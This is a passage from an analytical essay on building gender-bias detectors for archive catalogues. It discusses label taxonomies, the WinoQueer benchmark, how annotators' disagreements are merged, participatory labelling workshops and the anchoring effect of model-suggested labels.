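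*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes the workshops that followed, where participants labelled news coverage. They took place because both the researchers and the activists wanted to explore whether similar tools could improve how the media report on feminicide. One of the paper's six authors has monitored feminicide in Uruguay for more than ten years. The activists' continued interest suggests that they valued the earlier work, although any who had found it useless would probably have left.

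Kim and colleagues coded the 2022 project as both "collaborate" and "own". "Collaborate" seems the safer rating for the model's design, while "own" is reasonable for its purpose, since the activists were already doing the work the model was meant to support. This also gave them bargaining power, because they could carry on without the researchers if they disliked the tool. However, Kim and colleagues could not tell who had started the recruitment, and they list the project among the 20 that didn't fully explain their recruitment. It is therefore hard to judge which activists had this influence and which were not asked.

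The two projects are more alike than their ratings suggest, because in both, the people who would use the system had the most influence after the researchers. The women who were killed can't take part in the feminicide project, just as Dr Anderson can't take part in the Edinburgh one, and the activists act partly as the women's proxies.

### The case for lighter consultation

Sharing decisions takes time that many communities don't have. In Providence, nearly all of the elected residents were attending three to five meetings a week. Equally Safe Online's partner organisations are short of money and staff and often had to postpone or cancel sessions. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that participants "have a life to live", which is true, although the researcher was partly excusing how little he or she had asked of them.

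Researchers also face practical limits on whom they can include. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders, but said including it could have added years to the study because of obstacles such as ethics approval. The extra effort doesn't guarantee a useful system either. Three of the five interviewees said charities were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Some projects had ended when the researchers moved on, and in others the charity had changed how it collected its data.

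Lighter methods can reduce these burdens. Members of the careers chatbot's panel answered questionnaires when it suited them, and anonymity made it easier to disagree with senior colleagues. Another of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees used short surveys to keep in touch with people who didn't want to attend more workshops. Several interviewees argued that any participation was better than none, and one admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of participation.

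Arnstein would have said that some participation is no better than none, because a consultation that changes nothing still lets an organisation claim that it listened. The Denver case shows that consultation can work when the planners are willing to drop their plan. A short consultation is therefore easiest to defend when the researchers say beforehand which decisions are still open, and report afterwards what they changed and what they refused to change. If a group of Travellers can spare only two hours, the researchers should spend that time discussing whether to build the system, what it should flag and which errors would be worse, rather than details such as the colour of the highlighting.

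## Deciding what counts as bias

A community's advice about what to flag affects a bias-detection system only if it is reflected in the list of labels, because the model can't learn to flag a kind of bias that the list leaves out. The Edinburgh researchers began with a labelling scheme that another team had drawn up with language experts, and changed it after talking to archivists.

### From four kinds of bias to eleven labels

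Hitti, Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text*, wanted to train a program to recognise gender bias in writing. They separated structural bias, which shows in the grammar or in a single word, from contextual bias, which readers recognise only if they know something about society. Each had two subtypes:

- **Gender generalization (structural).** "A programmer must always carry his laptop" assumes that the programmer is a man.
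- **Explicit marking of sex (structural).** "Policemen" leaves out women who do the same job.
- **Societal stereotype (contextual).** "Senators need their wives to support them" gives wives a supporting role and assumes that senators are men.
- **Behavioural stereotype (contextual).** "All boys are aggressive" predicts behaviour from gender.

All four concern something in the sentence. The team also surveyed people from linguistics, sociolinguistics and gender studies. These respondents most often named stereotypes, generalisations and abusive language as kinds of bias, which is roughly what one would expect from people who study wording.

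Havens and colleagues took four labels from this scheme and added seven. They arranged the eleven in three groups.

| Group | Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person name | Feminine | A name that goes with feminine pronouns, titles or roles | "Jewel took an active interest in her husband's work" |
| | Masculine | A name that goes with masculine ones | "Martin Luther, the man and his work" |
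| | Non-binary | A name that goes with non-binary ones | Invented: Francis McDonald went to the university, "where they studied law" |
| | Unknown | A name with no gendered word to go by | Niecks, a candidate for "the Chair of Music" |
| Linguistic | Generalization | A gendered term for a group that may include other genders | "Diseases of Women", a medical class |
| | Gendered Role | A word for a role that carries a gender | "Ladies" in "New map of Scotland for Ladies Needlework" |
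| | Gendered Pronoun | "He", "she" and so on | "He obtained surgical qualifications" |
| Contextual | Stereotype | A reductive expectation of how someone behaves | Jewel accompanying her husband and "sitting on charitable committees" |
| | Omission | Someone's missing identity or contribution | "Picasso and his mistress" |
| | Occupation | A paid job | "surgeon with the Indian Medical Service" |
| | Empowering | A derogatory word that someone has reclaimed | Invented: a person who proudly calls themselves queer |

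Only Generalization, Stereotype and Omission mark wording as biased. The other labels mark wording for researchers to count. Calling a man "he" is not biased in itself, but a catalogue that uses "he" far more often than "she" probably contains more about men than about women.

The labels changed as researchers borrowed them. Hitti and colleagues classified a sentence about a programmer and "his laptop" as a generalisation, while the Edinburgh instructions give a very similar sentence as an example of a stereotype. *Gender Bias in Text* (2021) also builds on the 2019 scheme, but its categories are generic pronouns, sexism, occupational bias, exclusionary bias and semantics. Two systems trained on these lists could both report "gender bias" but detect different things.

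### Why "woman" became "feminine"

The annotators' instructions had labels for "woman" and "man", but during the labelling the researchers realised that the text couldn't support them. A description that calls someone "she" or "wife" shows how a cataloguer referred to that person, who might have been a cis woman, a trans woman or genderfluid. Cao and Daumé (2019) point out in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* that gender in language doesn't match gender in society one to one. For example, some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it. The team therefore renamed the labels "Feminine" and "Masculine", which describe the words around a name.

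Annotators labeled a name "Unknown" when the description in front of them didn't indicate the person's gender through a pronoun, a title such as "Mrs" or a role such as "son". They could not infer gender from a first name or an occupation, or look beyond that description. The researchers wanted to avoid misgendering anyone. They were also concerned that linking old and new descriptions could endanger people who change gender during their lives. "Unknown" became the most common of the four name labels.

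Havens and colleagues report that archive staff at the workshop on the trained models noticed an absurd result of the rule, a description in which Elizabeth II was labelled "Unknown". A participant objected that if the labels don't identify people by gender, "we're not recognizing that there were some women in power". Others pointed out that even an assumed gender is evidence of how society saw a person. So a rule that protects individuals can hide women when someone counts the labels across a collection. A project could reduce the problem by letting annotators use other records for well-documented public figures, while keeping the strict rule for everyone else.

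### What the archivists noticed was missing

None of the four subtypes from 2019 covers missing information. The team added "Omission" after the archivists pointed out that the records contained less information about women than about men. The label applies when a description focuses on one gender although others were involved, or defines a person only by their relation to someone else.

The instructions gave annotators several examples. "Mrs. John Williams" omits the woman's first name. "Mr. Arthur Cane and Mrs. Cane were married" gives only the husband's full name. "Edward Kerry, son of Sir James Kerry" leaves out Edward's mother. The label can also apply to men, as in "Mrs. Elizabeth Smith and her husband".

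"Omission" became the most used contextual label, with 4,032 uses in the data that later trained the models, compared with 1,601 for "Stereotype". A system built on the earlier list could not have recorded missing information, however good its model.

The count doesn't show that omissions of women are two and a half times as common as stereotypes about them. It combines women and men, and the definition of an omission includes every surname with only "Mrs" in front of it, which is much easier to spot than a stereotype. Annotators also applied the definition differently. One accepted an incomplete name if the full name appeared elsewhere in the collection, while two others wanted the full name in the same description. The archivists' observation was clearly worth following up, but how common the problem looks depends on how omissions are defined and annotated.

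A label for missing information is also hard for software to apply, because it has only the words that are there. A model can learn that "his wife" often goes with a missing name, but neither a model nor an annotator can detect, from the description alone, a woman it never mentions. The version of the Edinburgh model that did best on omissions found 57% of the labelled omissions but 77% of the labelled stereotypes, even though it had far more omissions to learn from. Havens and colleagues suspect this is because the wording of omissions varies more.

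The archivists' advice didn't remove every gap either. The "Occupation" label covers only paid job titles, and a workshop participant asked why "housekeeping" wasn't labeled. Women had often worked without pay or a title, so a label meant to help measure their place in the archive left out much of their work.

### Two labels that came to nothing

The label "Non-binary" was available from the start, but no annotator used it. This was partly predictable, because the instructions allowed only explicit evidence such as pronouns, and an early search of the text had found no exclusively non-binary forms such as "Mx". The example about Francis McDonald is invented because the catalogue contained no real one.

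Havens and colleagues warn against concluding that the collections contain no non-binary people. They cite the historian Norena Shopland, who finds that looking at what people did can help locate minoritised genders in old records, but cautions against assuming too much. All five annotators were women, but adding a non-binary annotator probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the rules would have been the same. The team would have needed other evidence, and perhaps people who knew how to search for it. The models had no "Non-binary" category because there were no examples to learn from.

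The label "Empowering" failed differently, because nobody used it for reclaimed words, as the team had intended. One annotator instead applied it 80 times, when an entry mentioned a woman's honours, described her as the active party in a marriage, or gave more detail about female relatives than male ones. The researchers left the label out of the combined data, and their 2025 list has ten labels.

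The label's intended meaning was a poor fit for a catalogue because archivists mostly write about other people. The annotator's own version was arguably more useful because it marked entries that treated women well, which the team could have compared with the omissions. Her 80 labels were too few to train a model, but a later project could define such a label properly and have every annotator look for it.

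### A benchmark built from a survey

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked the people affected by bias, whereas Edinburgh's archivists spoke about records of other people. Their benchmark, *WinoQueer*, is a standard test that researchers can run on many systems to measure whether language models have absorbed stereotypes about LGBTQ people. In an online survey, 295 LGBTQ adults described the stereotypes and biases that had harmed them. Harm could range from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job.

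The researchers read the answers and drew out 182 stereotypes. They combined these with sentence templates, common names and nine identity groups to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. In a typical pair, "LGBTQ people are sinful" stands beside "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test hides each word the sentences share, one at a time, and measures how strongly the model expects it given the rest:

score(sentence) = the sum of log P(hidden word | all the other words)

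For models that write from left to right, the test scores each word using only the words before it. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the sentence with the anti-LGBTQ stereotype higher, so 50 means no preference. Twenty models averaged 66.5, preferring the anti-LGBTQ sentence about twice as often as the other. These models were small by today's standards, and the largest had 7.1 billion parameters.

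The survey gave respondents real influence over the content, although the researchers chose which answers to use and wrote the sentences. Respondents were mostly American, younger people were overrepresented, and the sample had too few Black, Hispanic and Native American people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge all this. They add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is free of the stereotypes, and that nobody has properly defined what a score below 50 means.

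Other researchers have since reused the WinoQueer benchmark. *StereoDetect* (2025) took its stereotypes as data for a stereotype detector and had GPT-4o write sentences with the opposite meaning. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) criticises tests based on word probabilities as unrealistic. It keeps WinoQueer's definitions but tests whether a program classifies one sentence as following from another, for example whether "They are LGBTQ+" implies a stereotype. This test proved no better than those based on word probabilities.

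*PRIDE* (2025), a paper on reducing identity bias in language models, uses WinoQueer as a ready-made measure but mistakenly credits it to the team behind WinoBias, an older test. It rightly treats a score above 50 as a sign of anti-queer bias, but wrongly says that a model with such a score prefers the sentence about the dominant group. The model prefers the sentence that applies the stereotype to LGBTQ people.

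### The case for common measures

Local lists have a serious drawback. If Edinburgh and Newcastle each wrote their own definition of bias, nobody could tell whether a difference in their results came from the catalogues or from the definitions. An institution could also choose a definition that made it look good. With a common measure, outsiders can repeat a test and find mistakes. Felkner and colleagues had to correct their published scores because of a bug in the code, and errors like this are hard to find when every project uses a different test.

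Common measures also take less work. Labelling a fifth of Edinburgh's catalogue took about 400 hours, which a small archive could hardly spare. And a local list may be no use to anyone else. Edinburgh's archivists knew their own collections, but what they noticed may not be what matters most in Newcastle, where the models are now going.

Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that much of a shared list of stereotypes can apply across countries. Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, translated the American WinoQueer stereotypes and asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ people whether they recognised them. Of the 171 stereotypes, 145 passed this check. Respondents also supplied 22 new ones, including that queer people have blue hair or want attention.

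That may be too generous, because a stereotype passed if at least 30% of those who gave a definite answer recognised it, and only six to nine people rated each one. The list could include stereotypes that most raters did not recognise. The team also dropped "groomers" and "snowflakes" before the survey because they had no natural Dutch equivalent. *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports linguistic and cultural difficulties in adapting the same benchmark.

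In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) translated all of WinoQueer to compare their results with earlier work. They also made 387 new pairs from the experiences of 103 German-speaking queer people. Non-binary identities account for 26.4% of the new pairs and 3.8% of WinoQueer. Some of this gap comes from how Felkner and colleagues built WinoQueer, rather than from a difference between countries. They combined "non-binary" with only a third of the names but "bisexual" with all of them, so the 3.8% doesn't measure how often Americans reported bias against non-binary people.

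The main objection to common measures is that two numbers are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Blodgett and colleagues found that techniques for measuring bias in language systems were often "not comparable to one another", even when researchers used the same word for what they measured. "Racial bias" could mean that a program linked African-American names with unpleasant words, which concerns the people a text mentions, or that it scored African-American English as more offensive, which concerns the people who write it. Unless researchers state what is harmful, how, to whom and why, it is unclear what a bias score measures, however precise the score is.

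A widely used measure can also miss the harm people care about. Havens and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no correlation between scores on a common test of bias in word embeddings and bias in two practical tasks, one of which was detecting hate speech. A team could have improved its score on the test without making its hate-speech filter any fairer.

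This reply is a good objection only to common measures that don't state a harm. WinoQueer is both shared and based on harms that people reported. The mistake in *PRIDE* shows that people can confuse what a score means when a test moves from one paper to the next, and the same could happen with a local list when another archive adopts it. The German approach seems the most sensible for archives. Several archives could agree on a few common labels, such as one for women identified only through their husbands, state the harm, and report the results separately from those for local labels. They would still need to check the common labels with people in each place.

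### If all language is biased

If every description is biased, as Havens and colleagues hold, flagging one entry seems no more justified than flagging any other.

In this objection, "bias" means both having a point of view and doing harm. Every description has a point of view, but only some do harm. The Edinburgh definition covers wording that creates or reinforces unequal power by restricting some people's identities or favouring others. Calling a surgeon a surgeon reflects a choice about what to mention, but it doesn't diminish anybody.

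Reviewers can also compare two descriptions when neither is perfectly neutral. An entry on papers belonging to Florence Jewel Baillie summed up some of her news cuttings as housekeeping and "general interests". One workshop participant thought a man's reading would have been described more fully, or at least that hers should be, and suggested mentioning the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer and the Second World War as well as housekeeping. Another worried that calling the original a stereotype would be unjust to Baillie if housekeeping had been her life's mission. Someone still has to choose what the longer version includes, but it meets both concerns because it tells readers more about her and doesn't treat housekeeping as shameful.

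The objection applies more strongly to counting flags. "Diseases of Women" carries the Generalization label because people of other genders can have the same conditions, but a student's list of classes has to give the class its real name. A simple count gives that flag the same weight as the one on Picasso's unnamed "mistress". A catalogue with 500 flags could therefore be fairer than one with 300.

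Weighting the flags by seriousness would help, and the people affected could set the weights. Beuk and Spanakis asked respondents to rate each stereotype from −1 (not at all offensive) to +4 (extremely offensive). Most stereotypes scored around 3. "Are survivors" scored below zero, although they point out that it can still harm LGBTQ people by imposing a particular story on them. An archive that tried this should ask separately whether a phrase offends and whether it misrepresents someone. The entry on Dr Anderson, whose return to medicine "just wasn't to be", might offend hardly anyone but still mislead readers about why her career stalled.

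## Labelling text when annotators disagree

A bias-detection system learns from reference labels, the set of labels that its builders treat as correct, but annotators rarely agree on every label. Two people following the same instructions can read the entry on Dr Anderson's medical career and disagree about whether it contains a stereotype. The researchers then have to turn two answers into one, and the rule they use determines whose judgement the system learns.

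### Three ways to merge the same labels

Suppose Ada, Beth and Carol each read ten catalogue descriptions and mark the ones they find demeaning. Only Carol comes from a Traveller family.

| Descriptions | Who marks them | Majority vote | Keep every mark | Record the proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | All three | Demeaning | Demeaning | 3/3 |
| 3 and 4 | Ada and Beth | Demeaning | Demeaning | 2/3 |
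| 5, 6 and 7 | Carol | Not demeaning | Demeaning | 1/3 |
| 8 | Ada | Not demeaning | Demeaning | 1/3 |
| 9 and 10 | Nobody | Not demeaning | Not demeaning | 0/3 |

A majority vote marks four of the ten descriptions. It matches Beth's judgement on all ten, Ada's on nine and Carol's on only five. A system trained on the result would learn to ignore whatever Carol noticed in descriptions 5 to 7, although nobody decided she was wrong.

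Keeping every mark labels eight descriptions as demeaning. This includes Carol's three concerns but ignores her opinion that descriptions 3 and 4 are harmless, because the rule counts only yeses. It also treats a description that troubled one person the same as one that troubled all three.

Recording proportions preserves how far people agreed, and a program can train on these fractions instead of on a plain yes or no. However, descriptions 5 to 8 all get the same score, so the fractions don't show that Carol alone marked three of them. If those three are all about Travellers, that may be the most useful thing in the data. Only each annotator's original answers would show this pattern.

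### How the Edinburgh team merged its labels

The five Edinburgh annotators, all women, labelled 399,957 words. The team hired four of them, all PhD students, for their experience in gender studies or archives, and three had experience in both. Each of the four worked 72 hours at £18.52 an hour, for a total cost of £5,333.76. The fifth, the lead annotator, spent 86 hours on the labelling as part of her PhD.

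Two of the hired annotators labelled names and gendered words, and the other two labelled stereotypes, omissions and occupations. The lead annotator used all the labels. Havens and colleagues report that two people labelled 90% of the text with every kind of label and three people labelled the other 10%. But the lead annotator ran out of time before covering everything one of the pairs had read, so some passages may have had only one reader for a given label.

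The team then merged the five sets, partly by program and partly by hand:

1. The researchers spent an hour reviewing each annotator's labels for patterns and common mistakes.
2. When annotators had put different labels on the same words, the researchers compared them. For names and gendered words with three annotators, they took the label that two had chosen. For stereotypes, omissions and occupations, they kept every label that wasn't an obvious mistake.
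3. They left out one annotator's name labels altogether because of common mistakes.
4. When people had put the same label on overlapping words, they kept the longer passage.
5. They added the remaining labels that they had not judged incorrect.

This procedure combines the first two rules in the invented example. A majority decided how to label a name, while one annotator was enough to label text as a stereotype. This is reasonable because whether a description stereotypes someone is much less a matter of fact than whether it calls them "she".

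Merging reduced 76,543 labels to 55,260 by removing 21,283 duplicates, where more than one annotator had put the same label on the same or overlapping words. This removed evidence of agreement rather than dissent, so in the merged set an omission that three people noticed counts the same as one that a single person noticed. The team planned to publish a second version with the duplicates left in, which would let other researchers distinguish these cases.

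Keeping every stereotype label preserves minority opinions among the annotators, but it cannot capture a reading that none of them had. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that their five annotators were not very diverse in gender, which they attribute to the timetable and to who applied. They argue that a dataset made by women still challenges a record that men have dominated, which is a fair point about the archive but does not supply any readings the group missed.

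### What the agreement scores show

To measure agreement, the team treated one annotator's labels as the answer key and scored another's against it. Two labels counted as agreeing if they were the same and the words they covered overlapped. The table gives the F1 scores for the pairs of annotators who agreed least and most.

| Label | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered Pronoun | 0.93 | 0.98 |
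| Gendered Role | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Occupation | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Feminine (names) | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Stereotype | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Generalization | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Omission | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Every pair of annotators scored between 0.71 and 0.99 on gendered roles and pronouns, but no pair scored above 0.57 on stereotypes or 0.48 on omissions. The two hired annotators who labelled stereotypes agreed on 34 labels in the text they shared, but one used the label 161 more times and the other 60 more times.

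The high scores may be slightly inflated. A script first labelled pronouns, roles and occupations, and the annotators only corrected its mistakes. People who start from the same labels tend to finish with similar ones. This can't explain the whole gap, though, since the script also labelled occupations and agreement on them was noticeably lower.

The annotators look much more consistent when the team compares them with the merged set. Havens and colleagues give an average precision of 0.996 for omissions and 0.995 for stereotypes, with recall of 0.631 and 0.694. Precision is close to 1 because the merged set contains nearly all of each annotator's labels, so nearly all of them count as correct by definition. In the invented example, Ada marked five descriptions, and all five are among the eight that remain when the researchers keep every mark. Her precision is therefore 1, although she and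 Carol agreed on only two.

Recall is more informative. Ada's is five out of eight, or about 0.63, because Carol made the other three marks. Similarly, the average Edinburgh annotator marked about 63% of the merged omissions in the text she covered, and her colleagues marked the rest. The reference labels are those of a reader more sensitive than any of the five women, and the system's test scores measure how closely it matches that reader.

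That composite reader also resembles some annotators more than others. The lead annotator marked 83% of the merged omissions in her share of the text, while one of the hired annotators marked only 40%. Her looser rule on incomplete names helps explain the gap. When researchers keep every label, they adopt the broader definition of an omission without anyone having to argue for it. This approach preserves minority opinions better than a majority vote does, but it gives the most influence to the annotators who mark the most omissions.

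People who merge annotators' labels can add many of their own. The researchers redefined the Generalization label during the merging, and the merged set has 1,775 Generalization labels in the files that the lead annotator covered. She had applied 405 of them, and the two other annotators who used the label had applied at most 196 of the rest, so about two-thirds came from the merging. The new definition may well be better, but a model trained on these labels would learn it mainly from the researchers' judgments.

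### Mistakes, rules and opinions

Annotators can disagree because one of them overlooked something, they understood the instructions differently, or they hold different opinions about the same words. A rule that merges labels using only the labels themselves can't distinguish these causes.

Annotators often miss things in long labelling jobs. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for what the words revealed about the speaker, such as gender or being vegetarian. An expert later reviewed a subset chosen for disagreement. The original labels were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often only about 0.5. Annotators probably missed less in the whole collection, since the expert reviewed the difficult part. Still, if annotators miss labels far more often than they wrongly add them, a label that only one annotator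 gave is more likely to be right than wrong, which is an argument for keeping it.

Differences of opinion can instead depend on the topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares six people who labelled TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not. One used the label for 37% of comments, while the others ranged from 16% to 29%. The extra labels were concentrated in a few topics. On welfare and economic competition, this annotator's rate was 40 percentage points above the others', while on clear-cut comments it was within a few points of theirs. Adjusting all of this annotator's scores downwards to correct for strictness would have removed sound labels along with disputed ones.

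Asking annotators for reasons helps to show why they disagree. The Edinburgh annotators were asked to write a short note with every stereotype or omission they labelled, and one annotator's notes explained her rule about incomplete names. Without them, her low recall would have looked like carelessness. Notes take time, but researchers could ask for them only on the labels people are likely to dispute.

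### Labelling together

Annotators can also discuss a passage before anyone merges their labels. *Reimagining Data Work*, by Yujia Gao and colleagues, describes workshops where participants did this with news reports about gender-related violence. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, most of them activists, journalists or researchers. They labelled harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as explaining that a killing was part of a wider pattern.

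Fifty people joined the first workshop, which was held online in Spanish, English and Portuguese. In groups of five to ten, they each labelled a few articles using a draft list, then compared their answers. The researchers had hoped for one list that would work everywhere, but translation immediately caused problems. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and in Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because norms for documenting crimes differ between countries.

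Gao and colleagues held workshops to settle such questions, rather than take a majority vote or decide themselves. They ran separate workshops in Spanish, with about 30 people, and in English, with 14, and grouped people from the same country or region in threes to fives. They aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that people negotiate for one setting because the technology needs consistent labels. The participants don't have to agree about anything else.

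One group discussed a Cuban article about a man who had allegedly killed his former wife with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase sensationalism. A second, drawing on experience in Puerto Rico, pointed out that reports about poor communities name the weapon when reports about shootings often don't, so the detail makes the whole community look violent. The first participant accepted this and proposed widening the definition of "othering", the label for wording that presents people as alien. The discussion changed what the label meant, which a majority vote on the original labels could not have done.

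In a European group, two participants thought an article described a murder in too much detail. One of them also valued some of the detail, because as a researcher she had used such reports to piece together how the killer had controlled his victim. The group concluded that the list needed a label for excessive information in addition to the one for sensational language.

The method worked less well in English. Participants came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and they spent much of the discussion on how their countries differed, which they couldn't easily turn into an agreed list. The Spanish-speaking group was mostly Latin American, and the researchers acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier throughout. An archive that brought together Travellers, retired cataloguers and university managers could expect a harder negotiation.

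Discussion can also hide dissent, because a participant may give way to someone who is more confident or better known. Asking everyone to label the text alone first, and keeping those labels alongside the agreed ones, would show who changed their mind. This would add little work, since the workshops already began with individual reading. Gao and colleagues themselves question whether consensus is always necessary, and two participants later proposed a separate session on the remaining disagreements.

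### How to pay for judgement

After the workshops, 28 people went on labelling articles on their own, and the researchers had to decide what to pay them. They wanted to recognise the work without rewarding people only for speed. Reading about murdered women also upsets some people more than others, and neither the hours worked nor the number of articles labelled measures that.

Gao and colleagues considered asking the participants about payment, but feared burdening them with a question they had little power to influence, given the project's budget and the difficulty of sending money abroad. Everyone received $40, and people who labelled five or more articles received a further $50 to $150. The first workshop had been unpaid, but participants in the others had received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Feedback was mostly positive, although Gao and colleagues recognise that people may have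 kept complaints to themselves. Some payments arrived late, and researchers had to advance money themselves.

The compromise still paid people partly by volume. Participants labelled between one and 60 articles, and the most anyone could earn for 60 was $190, or about $3.17 per article. Awkwardly, the project was built on shared decisions but gave participants no say in this one. The researchers could have explained the fixed budget and asked participants how to divide it. Edinburgh's hourly wage was simpler and didn't penalise anyone for thinking longer about a difficult entry, but four students at one university are easier to employ than 28 people in many countries.

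### The case against forced consensus

Payment methods can affect how honestly annotators disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes workers on commercial platforms who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants, because an unusual answer can cost them their pay. When such workers agree, they may only have guessed alike. The review therefore recommends paying by time.

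The reviewers argue that majority voting then discards any remaining minority opinions. One study in the review simulated juries of annotators and found that changing their members altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. In another, students and community members labelled tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago. The students consistently underestimated aggression, while community members marked more posts, which the reviewers attribute to a wish to protect their neighbours. If researchers had combined these labels by majority vote and most of the annotators had been students, the students' labels would have overridden those of the people who knew the neighbourhood.

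The review shows that these problems occur in many settings, but it gives weaker evidence of how often they occur. It groups papers by theme, and most of its striking figures come from single studies. Five of the seven conferences focus on the human or social side of computing, so researchers who think that majority voting works well enough may be underrepresented. The perspective that consensus defaults to also depends on who the annotators are. Munir and colleagues write that it is typically Western, white and male, but the Edinburgh annotators included no men, and their shared perspective was more likely to be that of university-educated women.

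Munir and colleagues reject the idea of a single right answer for subjective tasks, but they also cite a finding that volunteers with relevant experience were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers, and accuracy requires a right answer. The two claims are compatible if the volunteers' tasks had answers that experience helps people find, such as what a slang term means. Whether that term demeans someone is a different kind of question, and a project should use different rules for the two, as the Edinburgh team did for names and stereotypes.

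### When a model proposes the labels

Munir and colleagues also find that annotators increasingly check labels a model has proposed instead of choosing their own. They warn of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Confirming a plausible suggestion takes much less effort than working out what is wrong with it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 paid online workers. The main task was to label 200 quotations from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a set of 20 labels. Five people read each quotation. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

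| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five annotators had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The last two rows should worry anyone who wants to use this method to save money or test a system. Annotators were no faster with the suggestions, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. GPT-4 itself did not change, but its score rose by 0.32 because the people producing the answer key had seen its answers. The suggestions also changed the findings about the community. Annotators found 19 people who based vaccine decisions on data when they had the suggestions, compared with four when they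 did not.

Schroeder and colleagues can't say which figure is closer to the truth. The unaided annotators had 20 labels to remember and may have missed some that fit, and people who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better. The workers were not specialists, and an archivist might be more willing to reject a bad suggestion, but the experiment did not test that.

Two later papers found less influence, although neither rules it out. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelling hateful posts agreed with each other about as well with a model's hints as without them. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. But the annotators had already worked with the hints before labelling 500 new posts without them, so they may have learned to label as the model does. The team then filtered the labels, which raised agreement to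 0.94 in both cases. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that labels made with a model's help had much the same distribution as labels from people alone. But sets with the same distribution can still differ on individual posts, and the all-human set reused the first annotator's labels from the assisted set.

In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own. This simple safeguard keeps their judgement independent, and the model's suggestions can still reveal what they missed. For example, the suggestions included an Italian line, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators had not recognised as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Munir and colleagues want to go further and let experts from the affected community veto a model's labels, but a veto is a weaker safeguard if those experts see the model's answer first.

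The same safeguard would help any archive that adopts the Edinburgh models. If its staff made reference labels by correcting the models' output, they would probably keep many of the five annotators' judgements without noticing, and the models would then score well against those labels.

### Publishing every annotator's labels

In 2022 the Edinburgh team said it would publish each annotator's labels as well as the merged set. Other researchers could then merge them by a different rule, or train a separate model on each annotator's labels and compare the results. An archive that found the strict rule on incomplete names unhelpful could give more weight to the annotator who had used a looser one. Outsiders could also check how the labels were merged, which is otherwise the least visible use of power in the project. Publishing the separate labels takes little extra work because they already exist.

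The first objection is privacy. A person's labels and notes record what she considers sexist, sentence by sentence, and a future employer or a hostile stranger might use that against her. Leaving out names gives little protection in a small team. Havens and colleagues thank their hired annotators by name and list the group's nationalities and some of their gender identities and sexualities. Someone who knew one of the annotators could probably work out which labels were hers. The risk could be greater for the 79 participants in the feminicide workshops. They came from 35 countries, an average of just over two per country, so adding a country to each set of labels would come close to identifying some of them.

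Small groups also make comparisons unreliable. One Edinburgh annotator described herself as a queer woman, but her labels alone cannot show how queer women in general read catalogues. Researchers often respond by dropping small groups from the analysis. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that researchers did so in 42% of experiments while preparing the data. That avoids a weak conclusion but also removes the people whose opinions are hardest to find elsewhere. It would be better to keep their labels and make no claim about the group.

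If researchers publish Carol's labels under the heading "Traveller", readers may take the three marks only she made as what Travellers think. She may have made them because of her background, because she used to work in an archive, or because she reads more carefully than Ada and Beth. Readers can't tell which from her labels alone. Munir and colleagues similarly criticise demographic categories as a poor substitute for what people have lived through, and recommend collecting fuller accounts in people's own words. Carol's note on why description 5 is demeaning would therefore be more useful than her ethnicity.

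These objections are mostly about attaching identities to labels, so a project can largely address them by keeping the two apart. It could publish each person's labels under a random code, describe the annotators only as a group, and let researchers apply for anything more detailed. This conflicts a little with the data statement, which asks for annotators' demographic details, but a group summary is usually enough to show who was missing. Annotators' notes need more care because people can give away who they are in them. Annotators should see what the team intends to publish and be able to withdraw their notes or individual labels without losing pay.

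## Testing the system with the people who would use it

The Edinburgh team trained its models on the merged labels, then tested them by scoring them against those labels and by holding a workshop with staff who work on the university's collections. Neither test involved the people the catalogue describes.

### How the classifiers work

The system uses three kinds of program, called classifiers, that each apply different labels. A word classifier marks gendered pronouns, gendered roles and generalisations. A name classifier marks people's names and job titles. An omission and stereotype classifier labels a whole description as containing an omission, a stereotype, both or neither. An archive looking for bias would mostly want this last one.

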